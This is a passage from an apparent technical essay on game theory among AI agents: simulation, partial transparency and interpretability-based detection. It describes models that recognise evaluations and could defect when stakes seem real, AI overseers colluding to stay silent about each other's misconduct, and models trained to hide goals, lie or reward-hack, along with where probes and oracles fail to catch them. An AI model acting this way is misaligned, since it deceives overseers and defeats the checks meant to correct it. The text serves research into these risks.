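Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. An agent that cooperates only when it recognises a simulation would have to recognise more than two-thirds of simulations for deviating to be worthwhile. At a recognition rate of 20.6%, $a = 0.206$, and even with $b = 1$ the left side is only about 1.6.

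Recognising real play is a more dangerous skill. An agent that cooperates by default and defects only when it is certain that the stakes are real has $a = 1$, so it profits at any $b$ above zero. A payment that clears at a known bank might make it certain. How often a model recognises tests is poor evidence of whether it can recognise real play, and a model may also recognise a test without showing it.

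Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, say that one limitation of the approach is that agents must be unable to tell simulation from reality. They warn that this may be hard to ensure as situations become more complicated and agents more capable.

### Paying to simulate

Their paper mainly studies the case where only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If she accepts and the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble earn $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and all the profit, $150,000 in total. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, which lets Alice hire a programmer for $7,000 to run the assistant and see exactly what it will do.

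This helps, but it doesn't lead to full cooperation. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would gain by defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise. Simulating spares her a $100,000 loss in 7% of cases, which is worth exactly what it costs. Bobble expects $25,000 whether it cooperates or defects, because defecting brings in $150,000 one time in six. Alice averages $16,250. (There is still an equilibrium in which she walks away.)

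Alice still simulates five times in six when simulation gets cheaper, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble defects less often instead. If simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time.

When lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game. Kovařík and colleagues prove this under a technical condition on ties.

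In other games, simulation can hurt both players. In one example, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect her share with a four-letter password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the partnership, which leaves both worse off than if simulation had been too expensive to use.

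In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. Bargaining over a price is partly zero-sum. A manufacturer that could run the supplier's agent at will could test offers until it found the lowest price the agent would accept.

### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

Alice's simulation reveals what the assistant will do, including the result of any random draw. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues instead let the simulator learn an agent's probabilities but not its draws. In rock-paper-scissors against a robot that picks each move with equal probability, a player who can predict the draw wins every time, while one who knows only the probabilities gains no advantage.

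In a simple trust game, this change removes the benefit of simulation. Suppose Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If Bob's robot cooperates, each of them earns $20,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and he gains it. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000. Alice would lend if she saw that the robot always cooperated, but she would also lend if she saw that it cooperated 99% of the time, so Bob can lower the rate. He can keep lowering it to 83.3%, where her expected profit from lending is zero. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob's robot defects and Alice refuses to lend.

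After simulating Bob, Alice does whatever is best for her, so Bob faces no consequences if his probability of cooperating drops from 100% to 99%. The grounded FairBot avoids this problem because it has committed to reducing its own cooperation almost one for one with its opponent's. It can deter small deviations without predicting any particular draw, but only because it can bind itself in advance.

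Kovařík and colleagues also show how simulation can help without such a commitment. Suppose Alice can choose partial trust, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She prefers partial trust to full trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Bob earns less from partial trust, so he doesn't want the cooperation rate to fall below that. At 88%, full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, which more than covers the cost of simulation. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits this robot and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating, and both profit.

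Unpredictable draws can help when cooperation depends on privacy. The 2024 paper proves that in some such games, outcomes are better when the simulator learns only the probabilities than when it learns the exact action. In the password example, a simulator that can't predict the draw learns only that the partner picks her password at random, so the money is safe. Being able to predict an agent's draws is therefore neither better nor worse for the players in general. There is probably no quick test for whether a given game benefits, since Kovařík and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard, so no known method answers it efficiently for all large games.

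### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

A simulator that can commit to a rule can also handle an opponent whose random choices it can't predict, by simulating that opponent more than once. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and the second player either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose she sends the money only if the second player returns the $4 in a simulation. If he keeps everything with probability $g$, his average payoff in dollars is $(1-g)(2+4g)$, which for small $g$ is more than the $2 he would get by always returning the $4. If she instead requires him to return the $4 in two independent simulations, his average payoff is $(1-g)^2(2+4g)$, which is never more than $2.

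The number of runs needed depends on how tempting it is to defect. By the same calculation, if Alice could not predict the draws of Bobble's assistant, she would need to run it five times and commit to trusting it only if it cooperated every time. With four runs, Bobble would still gain by having it defect occasionally.

Repeated runs are safe in this example because the second player's program doesn't simulate anyone. If every program simulates several others, the computation may never end. Suppose three players submit grounded FairBots that each simulate both opponents. Each run that doesn't stop immediately starts two more, and at $\epsilon = 0.05$ the whole process has about a 5% chance of finishing.

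Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random round number for an imaginary repeated game. A program in the first round acts immediately. A program in a later round simulates all the programs in every earlier round and responds to what they did. Programs in this model receive their random numbers as input, so the simulator can choose numbers that place the simulated programs in earlier rounds. The process ends because each simulated program is in an earlier round than its simulator.

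If the programs also share a source of random numbers, they can sustain every payoff combination that the players could reach by coordinating, provided each player gets more than its floor. With only private random numbers, they cannot sustain some of these combinations, including some that need no coordination. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here avoids this loss because each player's payoff, $3q - p$, is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions. Cooper and colleagues show that in games of this form, private randomness is enough to sustain every payoff combination that the players can reach by acting independently, provided each gets more than its floor.

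An example with three pirates shows why some outcomes can't be sustained. Each pirate receives 10 gold pieces if all cooperate, and a lone defector receives 14. If two pirates hire lawyers, they enforce a split that gives everyone 9, but one lawyer can do nothing against a defector. A pirate can exploit this by defecting with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays fixed across all the simulations within one program's run. Each of the others notices at most three-quarters of the time, and they notice independently because their random numbers are private. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases, so the defector averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. Punishing him by defecting doesn't deter him either. Under mild conditions, Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs relying only on simulation and private randomness can sustain full cooperation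 in this game.

### Why the same model can give different answers

A simulator would choose a language model's random draws by setting the seed, the number from which the sampling software generates them. The owner can also remove the draws by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Either way, the same model and prompt should give the same answer, but in practice they often give different ones.

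The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 is 1000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1000 + (4 + 4) is 1010. A model performs a vast number of such additions for every token. Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers, so an agent's answer may depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one is ranked higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

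In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the key operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This makes one installation repeatable, but a simulator with a different chip or software may still add numbers in a different order and get a different answer.

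How much rounding differences matter depends on what the simulation is for. The grounded FairBot needs only a simulated agent that cooperates about as often as the real one, so the differences are harmless unless they change that rate. Alice needs the assistant's exact action, and Cooper and colleagues' programs need control over each other's random draws. Checking a past run by repeating it also requires the answers to match.

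### Everything else the simulator has to copy

To simulate the supplier's agent, the manufacturer needs the weights, a repeatable installation, and the private prompt. If both companies use the grounded FairBot, each needs a runnable copy of the other's agent, including its price limits, before the talks begin.

The agent's memory raises the same problem. A copy without the agent's notes could behave quite differently from the agent, but sharing the notes would reveal what the supplier knows about its other customers.

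Tools are harder to copy, because a simulated agent must not place real orders or send real payments. The simulator has to fake the tools' replies, and a slightly inaccurate reply gives the agent a clue that it is being simulated. Live data is also hard to copy. If the agent looks up the price of steel, the simulator must supply a price, and the real price may have changed by the time the agent acts. The simulation can then be wrong even though no one cheated.

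The supplier could avoid handing anything over by running the agent itself and letting the manufacturer send it test offers. But the supplier would then control the machine that answers, and its scaffold could send test offers to a cooperative prompt and real offers to a ruthless one, unless the two kinds of offer look the same. That gives $a = b = 1$, even if the model itself cannot distinguish tests from real offers.

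## Cooperation when agents see each other only in part

A manufacturer that can only send test offers to the supplier's agent sees how the agent answers them, but not its weights or prompt, and can't be sure how the agent will answer anything else. CliqueBot and DupocBot need the opponent's full text, and the grounded FairBot needs a copy that it can run, so none of them works here without changes. Whether the two companies can still cooperate depends on whether the manufacturer could tell if the supplier's agent behaved differently.

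### Beliefs in place of source code

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency with a transparency map. Both players choose from the same finite list of programs. The map assigns each program a belief, which is a probability for every program on the list, and the opponent receives this belief instead of the program's text. For example, if agents learn only which company built their opponent, and that company built three of the programs, the belief might give each of the three a probability of 1/3.

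We write $\tau(b)$ for the belief that program $b$ produces. If the players submit $a$ and $b$, $a$ runs with $\tau(b)$ as its input, $b$ runs with $\tau(a)$, and the players receive the base-game payoffs for the resulting actions. If $\tau(b)$ gives probability 1 to $b$ for every $b$, this is the fully transparent program game of the earlier sections. If $\tau(b)$ is the same for every $b$, the programs receive no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

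A program is less protected from exploitation when it has to rely on a belief about which program its opponent is running. DupocBot is never exploited under full transparency. Its counterpart under partial transparency checks every program that has a positive probability and cooperates if the programs that pass have enough total probability, so it can be exploited if the actual opponent is one that failed.

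### Deviations that the other side cannot see

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what its opponent observes. More exactly, for every program p the player might submit, every belief b that p might receive, and every action a in the base game, there must be a program that produces the same belief in the opponent as p does and takes action a when it receives b.

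Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. ("Pure" means the players don't randomise over programs or actions.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, take any pure program equilibrium and suppose that the first player's program takes action $a_1$ and the second player's takes $a_2$. Let $x$ be a best action for the first player against $a_2$. By assumption, the first player can substitute a program that takes $x$ and produces the same belief as before. The second player's program then receives the same input, so it still takes $a_2$, and the first player gets the payoff for $x$ against $a_2$. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, this payoff can't be higher than before, so $a_1$ was already a best action against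 $a_2$. The same argument applies to the second player, so $(a_1, a_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that ignore their input and take the equilibrium actions.

The theorem implies that selfish companies can't sustain cooperation if each learns only that the other's agent runs on the same base model as its own. Either company can use its private prompt to tell its agent to defect, and the other will still see the same base model. This is true no matter how similarly the two agents behave by default.

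Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as another example. An agent can deviate undetectably on any input outside the test set.

Their result resembles Bengt Holmström's 1979 finding that an additional signal can improve the best employment contract only if it carries further information about what the employee did. Similarly, a signal about an agent can be detailed and accurate without helping cooperation. The supplier could publish its model's size, training data and scores on a hundred benchmarks, but these would not help if the supplier could make its agent defect without changing any of them.

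### A detector that makes mistakes

In many cases, a deviation only sometimes changes what the other player sees. Suppose each player submits a program that runs a detector on the opponent's program and cooperates unless the detector flags it. The detector has probability $d$ of flagging a program that always defects and probability $f$ of wrongly flagging one of these conditional cooperators.

If both players submit conditional cooperators, each cooperates with probability $1-f$. A player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here is $3q - p$, where $p$ is its own probability of cooperating and $q$ is the opponent's, so each player averages $2(1-f)$. A player who submits a defector instead has $p = 0$ and meets cooperation with probability $1-d$, for an average of $3(1-d)$. Conditional cooperation does at least as well if $2(1-f) \ge 3(1-d)$, which is the same as

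$$3(d-f) \ge 1-f.$$

A detector without false alarms therefore needs to catch only a third of defectors. If $f = 0.1$, it needs to catch 40% of them, and each player's payoff from cooperation drops from 2 to 1.8. Making the detector stricter usually raises both $d$ and $f$, which strengthens the incentive to cooperate only if $d$ rises by more than two-thirds as much as $f$.

These requirements are modest because of the payoffs. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$, a detector without false alarms has to catch at least a share $c/b$ of defectors. Here $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, so it has to catch a third. If $b$ were 1.25, it would have to catch 80%.

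The detector also has to catch partial defection. Suppose it flags every program that defects at least half the time and passes all others. It catches every full-time defector and raises no false alarms, so $d = 1$ and $f = 0$. But a program that defects 40% of the time passes, so its opponent still cooperates fully. That program averages 2.4, more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

### How much transparency eight programs need

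Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency with the same eight programs and payoffs as in their full-transparency simulations. The programs include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, several that simulate how their opponent treats those two, and DupocBot. The experiment used two kinds of signal. Two programs are close under the behavioural signal if they take the same action against most of the eight, and close under the syntactic signal if few edits turn one program's code into the other's. With either signal, the belief about the opponent concentrates on programs close to the actual one, and a single setting controls how strongly.

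To compare the signals, Duclaux and colleagues defined a transparency level $t$. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of the eight programs, there are $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of uncertainty, and $t$ is the fraction of this uncertainty that one random draw from the belief removes on average. At $t = 0$ the draw gives no information about the opponent, and at $t = 1$ it identifies the opponent.

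Each program also has a caution level, the minimum probability it must assign to facing a suitable opponent before it cooperates. A suitable opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew exactly which program it faced. The table gives the lowest tested transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural signal** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
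| **Syntactic signal** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection at $t = 0.47$, but full cooperation becomes possible at $t = 0.48$. At caution 1, cooperation requires full transparency, because with anything less, an agent still assigns some probability to the other being the program that always defects.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. But when Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations, at or above the threshold every population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with the behavioural signal, where they cycled without settling.

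The thresholds depend heavily on how the eight programs use their beliefs. The programs add up probabilities, so the table shows how sharp a belief has to be for that rule to work. Cooperation itself may require a much less sharp belief, because at any transparency above zero the actual opponent is the most probable program in the belief, and a program that picked the most probable candidate would identify its opponent every time.

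How DupocBot plays against two of the other programs depends on the open problem about proof lengths. The figures above assume that the proofs it would need are too long. If they are short enough, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at low transparency, followed by a range with none, so there is no single transparency threshold for cooperation.

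The agents in the experiment were eight short programs, none of them a neural network, and they differ greatly from language models. Even within the theory, it is unknown whether more transparency always permits at least as much cooperation as less transparency does. More transparency helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes their inputs, which may change what they do.

### A single number for similarity

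*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) reduces the signal to one number that measures how different the two agents are. Each principal submits a policy, a rule that turns this number into an action. As in program games, the principals choose their policies knowing the choice will affect what the other side observes.

In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and the agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each agent. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate.

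Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1. Its own agent cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it cooperates 80% of the time. The other agent cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9, so it cooperates 90% of the time. With these payoffs, the first principal gets $3 \times 0.9 - 0.8 = 1.9$, down from 2. Deviating lowers its payoff because the other agent's cooperation rate falls by half as much as the deviator's, and a fall a third as large as the deviator's would have been enough to deter it.

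Setting both thresholds to 0.5 is also an equilibrium, and so is setting both to zero, which makes both agents always defect. The principals still need a way to reach the cooperative equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how different the agents' policies are can support as much cooperation as full transparency. For any combination of strategies that gives each player more than its floor, some measure of difference makes those strategies an equilibrium outcome. The proof uses a measure that returns 0 if both principals submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each agreed policy punishes the other player when it observes a 1.

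This measure incorporates CliqueBot's comparison. The agents need very little information, but whoever computes the number must be able to recognise any deviation from the agreed policies. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could provide the number, or that agents might notice that the same code base produced them both. As the shared base model example showed, evidence of a common code base is useful only if the principals can't change their agents' behaviour without also changing that evidence.

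More natural measures support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier to choose among equilibria. A second theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It assumes that the measure is symmetric between the players, is lowest between copies, and gives little information when it is high. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs if no other equilibrium is better for both. If the payoffs were unequal, the principal who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This excludes the unequal outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

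Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network cooperates to the extent that its outputs approximate one complicated function and defects to the extent that they approximate another. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The difference measure is the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a range of inputs, plus noise. Neither network has to read the other's weights, so the representational bottleneck Lin and colleagues describe doesn't arise.

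The networks took turns training, each learning to do as well as possible against the other's current version. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or near mutual defection. A network benefits from cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, which a random network does not do.

In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both copies of itself and random networks, which in this game means cooperating with the copies and defecting against the rest. The networks then trained against each other, and in 26 of these runs they ended up partly cooperating. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by about 0.04 on average, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs. But the networks had cooperated almost fully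 before training against each other, and lost part of that cooperation during the training. Hutter's simple learners also lost their initial cooperation.

### Language models that are told they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and asked them to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of its responses, but always defected at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Kundu and colleagues collected only ten responses per setting, so small differences between models mean little.

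In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff, and many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used here, a mutual cooperator who thinks the other player would also defect with probability $s$ expects $3(1-s)$ from defecting, instead of 2 from cooperating. On this reasoning, it should cooperate if $s$ is at least 1/3, which is also the share of defectors that a detector without false alarms has to catch.

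A detector responds to what the principal submits, but the models in this experiment saw a score that was already fixed, so defecting couldn't lower it. To cooperate for selfish reasons, a model has to treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, even though it can't influence the other. Evidential decision theory recommends this, while causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice brings about, recommends defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the principals, who can change the score by submitting a different policy.

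A model that relies on a fixed score can be exploited, because an opponent that could put a high score into its prompt could defect while the model cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated to some extent even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a further test on five of the models, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to meaningful ones.

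Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores by comparing the models' answers to four sets of questions. When the scores came from questions about moral choices or personality, the models moved about 72% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, led to almost no cooperation because the models' answers differed so much.

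But high scores were poor evidence of how an opponent would play. On the other three sets of questions, every pair of the five models scored at least 62%, including the pairs with GPT 5.4 mini, which kept defecting. When the models read each other's explanations and rated their similarity themselves, the ratings were high even for the exam questions. A useful score would have to measure what the agents do in the game they are playing, as the score in the neural-network experiment does.

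### Disclosing private information on conditions

Sometimes an agent can predict how the other side will act but doesn't know its circumstances. Suppose the supplier can produce a part for $60 and names a single price. It knows that the most the manufacturer will pay is either $100 or $70, with equal probability. Asking for $100 earns the supplier $40 half the time, for an average of $20, while asking for $70 earns it $10 every time. It therefore asks for $100, and a manufacturer with a limit of $70 refuses, although both would have gained from a price of $65.

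Disclosing the limit doesn't help the manufacturer, because the supplier would then charge exactly that amount. But suppose the manufacturer's agent reveals its limit only to a program that commits to charging $96 if the limit is $100 and $68 if it is $70. A supplier that submits such a program always makes a sale and averages $22, and the manufacturer gains $4 or $2 instead of nothing. If the supplier submits any other program, the limit stays secret and the supplier averages $20, as before.

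DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, develop a general theory of such arrangements. As in the work of Kalai and colleagues, players can commit to actions that depend on each other's commitments, but here they can also disclose private information conditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for outcomes to be ex post efficient without a mediator, meaning that even once all private information is known, no alternative would be better for everyone. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describes cases in which players can fully cooperate with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure.

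They also show how programs can implement the scheme. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, each program simulates each opponent once, then either plays the agreed strategy or punishes a player who deviated. With two players, this is very similar to the grounded FairBot, with the agreed strategy in place of cooperation and the harshest available punishment in place of defection. The resulting equilibria are approximate, meaning a player might still gain by deviating, but only slightly.

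The ability to commit matters as much as the ability to disclose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that can privately give a defender information that helps it guess correctly. Once the AI has the information, sharing it always helps the defender, so the AI always shares it. The attacker foresees this and switches to an option that benefits it even if the defender guesses correctly. The defender's payoff is then 2, compared with 3 without the AI. If the AI could commit in advance to staying silent, the defender would get 3 again.

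Conditional disclosure is hard for real agents to carry out. In the example, the manufacturer must prove its limit, because otherwise a manufacturer with a limit of $100 would claim $70 and pay $68. The manufacturer's agent must also know how the supplier's program will set the price. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments of this kind require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

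The supplier's agent might also learn the limit, back out, and use the information in the next round of talks. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes running the agents on secure hardware that would delete the information if they failed to reach a deal. Unlike a person, a program might be able to prove that it has forgotten something, if the hardware can show that no copy remains.

### When cooperation is collusion

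The payoffs in these games only measure what the players gain or lose, so an outcome that is good for both players may be bad for others. For example, two suppliers' agents may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma where undercutting the other's price is defection. If they cooperate by both keeping their prices high, the manufacturer pays more.

Duclaux and colleagues interpret their result in terms of collusion between AI agents that are meant to check each other, as some safety methods require. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposing sides so that each exposes the other's errors, and in some forms of oversight one model reviews another's work. If two agents would both benefit from staying silent about each other's misconduct, but each is tempted to report the other, then mutual silence is mutual cooperation. The thresholds in the table then mark the point at which collusion becomes possible,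 and the protocol's designer would want to stay below them. Kundu and colleagues similarly warn that agents which recognise each other as similar may collude against their users or third parties.

The theorem about undetectable deviations is useful to such a designer because it shows that no equilibrium in pure programs sustains mutual silence if each agent can switch from silence to reporting without changing anything the other can observe. Private instructions and a confidential channel for reports would help hide the switch. Where the agents get some information about each other, a larger reward for reporting makes collusion harder. With the payoffs used here, if an agent forgoes 2 instead of 1 by staying silent, each agent would have to detect two-thirds of would-be informers, instead of one-third, for silence to be worthwhile.

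These measures assume agents that choose whatever is best for themselves. The models that cooperated because of a random score weren't responding to any real information about their opponent, so withholding information might not stop them from cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues expect more transparency to lead to more collusion in leading language models too, but they haven't tested this.

The objection is compatible with giving human overseers full access to both agents, because a transparency map covers only what the agents observe about each other. For example, an auditor could read all the code and messages of the two suppliers' agents while the agents remain unable to identify each other. This separation becomes harder to maintain if the agents can use the same tools as the auditor.

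## What interpretability can show about another agent's decisions

The earlier example described a detector by how often it flags defectors and how often it mistakenly flags cooperators. Interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, is the field most likely to supply a real detector for language models. The manufacturer would need a prediction of what the supplier's agent will do in these particular talks, with known error rates. The prediction must also be reliable when the supplier would profit from misleading whoever checks.

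Most interpretability research aims to help a developer understand its own model or audit it for problems before release. The developer has the weights and the training data, and can repeat an experiment as often as it likes. The manufacturer has no such access, and it also faces a supplier that may have good reason to deceive it.

Most of the methods work with activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. Activations change from one conversation to the next while the weights stay fixed, so they can carry information about what the model is doing in a particular conversation.

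### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one property, such as whether the model is lying. Before training one, someone has to choose the property and collect labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood that a reader could recognise from the text itself or from common knowledge.

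They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could recognise from the text. The test used eight variants of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The researchers also asked the variants about goals they did not have, so the same denial could be a lie from one variant and true from another.

The usual measure for such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50%. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight variants, 81% and 83% on two, and only 63% on the last. In the best case, a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials caught 94% of the lies.

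These results are a big improvement on the earlier ones from Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the variants and found probes ineffective on them. But the researchers kept only lies that another model had spotted by reading the variant's reasoning, and then removed the reasoning before running the probe. The figures therefore don't show how well a probe detects lies that can't be spotted in the reasoning, which may be the hardest cases. Asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies is simpler and worked about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

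The variant with the best score exposed a more serious weakness. It steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt identified a free-tier customer, it behaved like the original model, and the probe flagged 2% of its denials, no more often than it flagged honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the model may in a sense believe its denial. Even so, the manufacturer could be misled if it inspected the agent in one role and then negotiated with it in the other.

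### Features, circuits and unspoken words

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Feature analysis learns a long list of recurring patterns, or features, and breaks each activation down into a few of them. A person or another model must then work out what each feature stands for by looking at texts that activate it strongly. Circuit analysis traces which features led to a particular output on a single prompt and produces a diagram of the computation.

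Such a diagram is closer to what the manufacturer wants than a lie score is, because it concerns one decision. But it takes a lot of work to produce, and its list of features can be incomplete. Circuit studies also tend to report worked examples rather than error rates, so it is hard to say how often a detector built on circuits would miss a defector.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Let $h_\ell$ be an activation at layer $\ell$. Changing it slightly would change the model's final-layer activations, now and later in the text. The lens averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and then scores every token in the vocabulary using

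$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),$$

where norm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the matrix with which the model turns its final activations into token scores. Words at the top of the list are ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it says them in this conversation.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues compared a normal model with versions that cheated at coding tasks or were on the way to doing so. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked high in these versions as the response began, but rarely in the normal model. Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it.

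Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these words is enough. A plan may not show up clearly if its main concept has no one-word name, and a habit that training has made automatic may bypass this part of the model's processing. Anthropic, where the work was done, notes that a model can still talk normally when it is prevented from using this part. A bargaining tactic that an agent has practised thousands of times could be automatic in the same way.

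### Models that describe activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The user adds those activations to the oracle's own at marked positions in its prompt, then asks a question and gets an answer in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, which can be used for only one question, the same oracle can answer many.

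*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested how often four activation oracles could identify a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never say. There were 20 possible words, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The oracles were right in 22% to 43% of cases when they answered freely, and in 53% to 65% when they scored each of the 20 words instead.

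That is well above chance, but the oracles' stated confidence was useless. One wrote "100" on practically every answer, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Other measures worked better, such as how often an oracle repeated an answer when asked 20 times. With the list of words available, the half of the answers that scored highest on these measures was right at least 90% of the time. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list, and Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest and most important case.

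Activation oracles have done worse on open-ended safety questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to check, and that pressing for detail produced confident but made-up answers. Many apparent successes came from paraphrasing text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes changes that made the oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

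Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid needing them by training two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation is inaccurate and both models score badly. The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions.

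One of their examples comes close to reading a decision before an agent acts on it, though the model had no reason to hide this decision. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the plan in the description to "mouse" and fed the difference back into the model, which then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The intervention worked about half the time.

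### Audits for hidden objectives

A blind audit tests whether people or automated agents can find a model's objective without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues built a widely used test case by training a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade its answers. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that the graders give those recipes higher scores. The model also conceals this objective from users. Marks and colleagues then tested whether teams with different levels of access could discover it.

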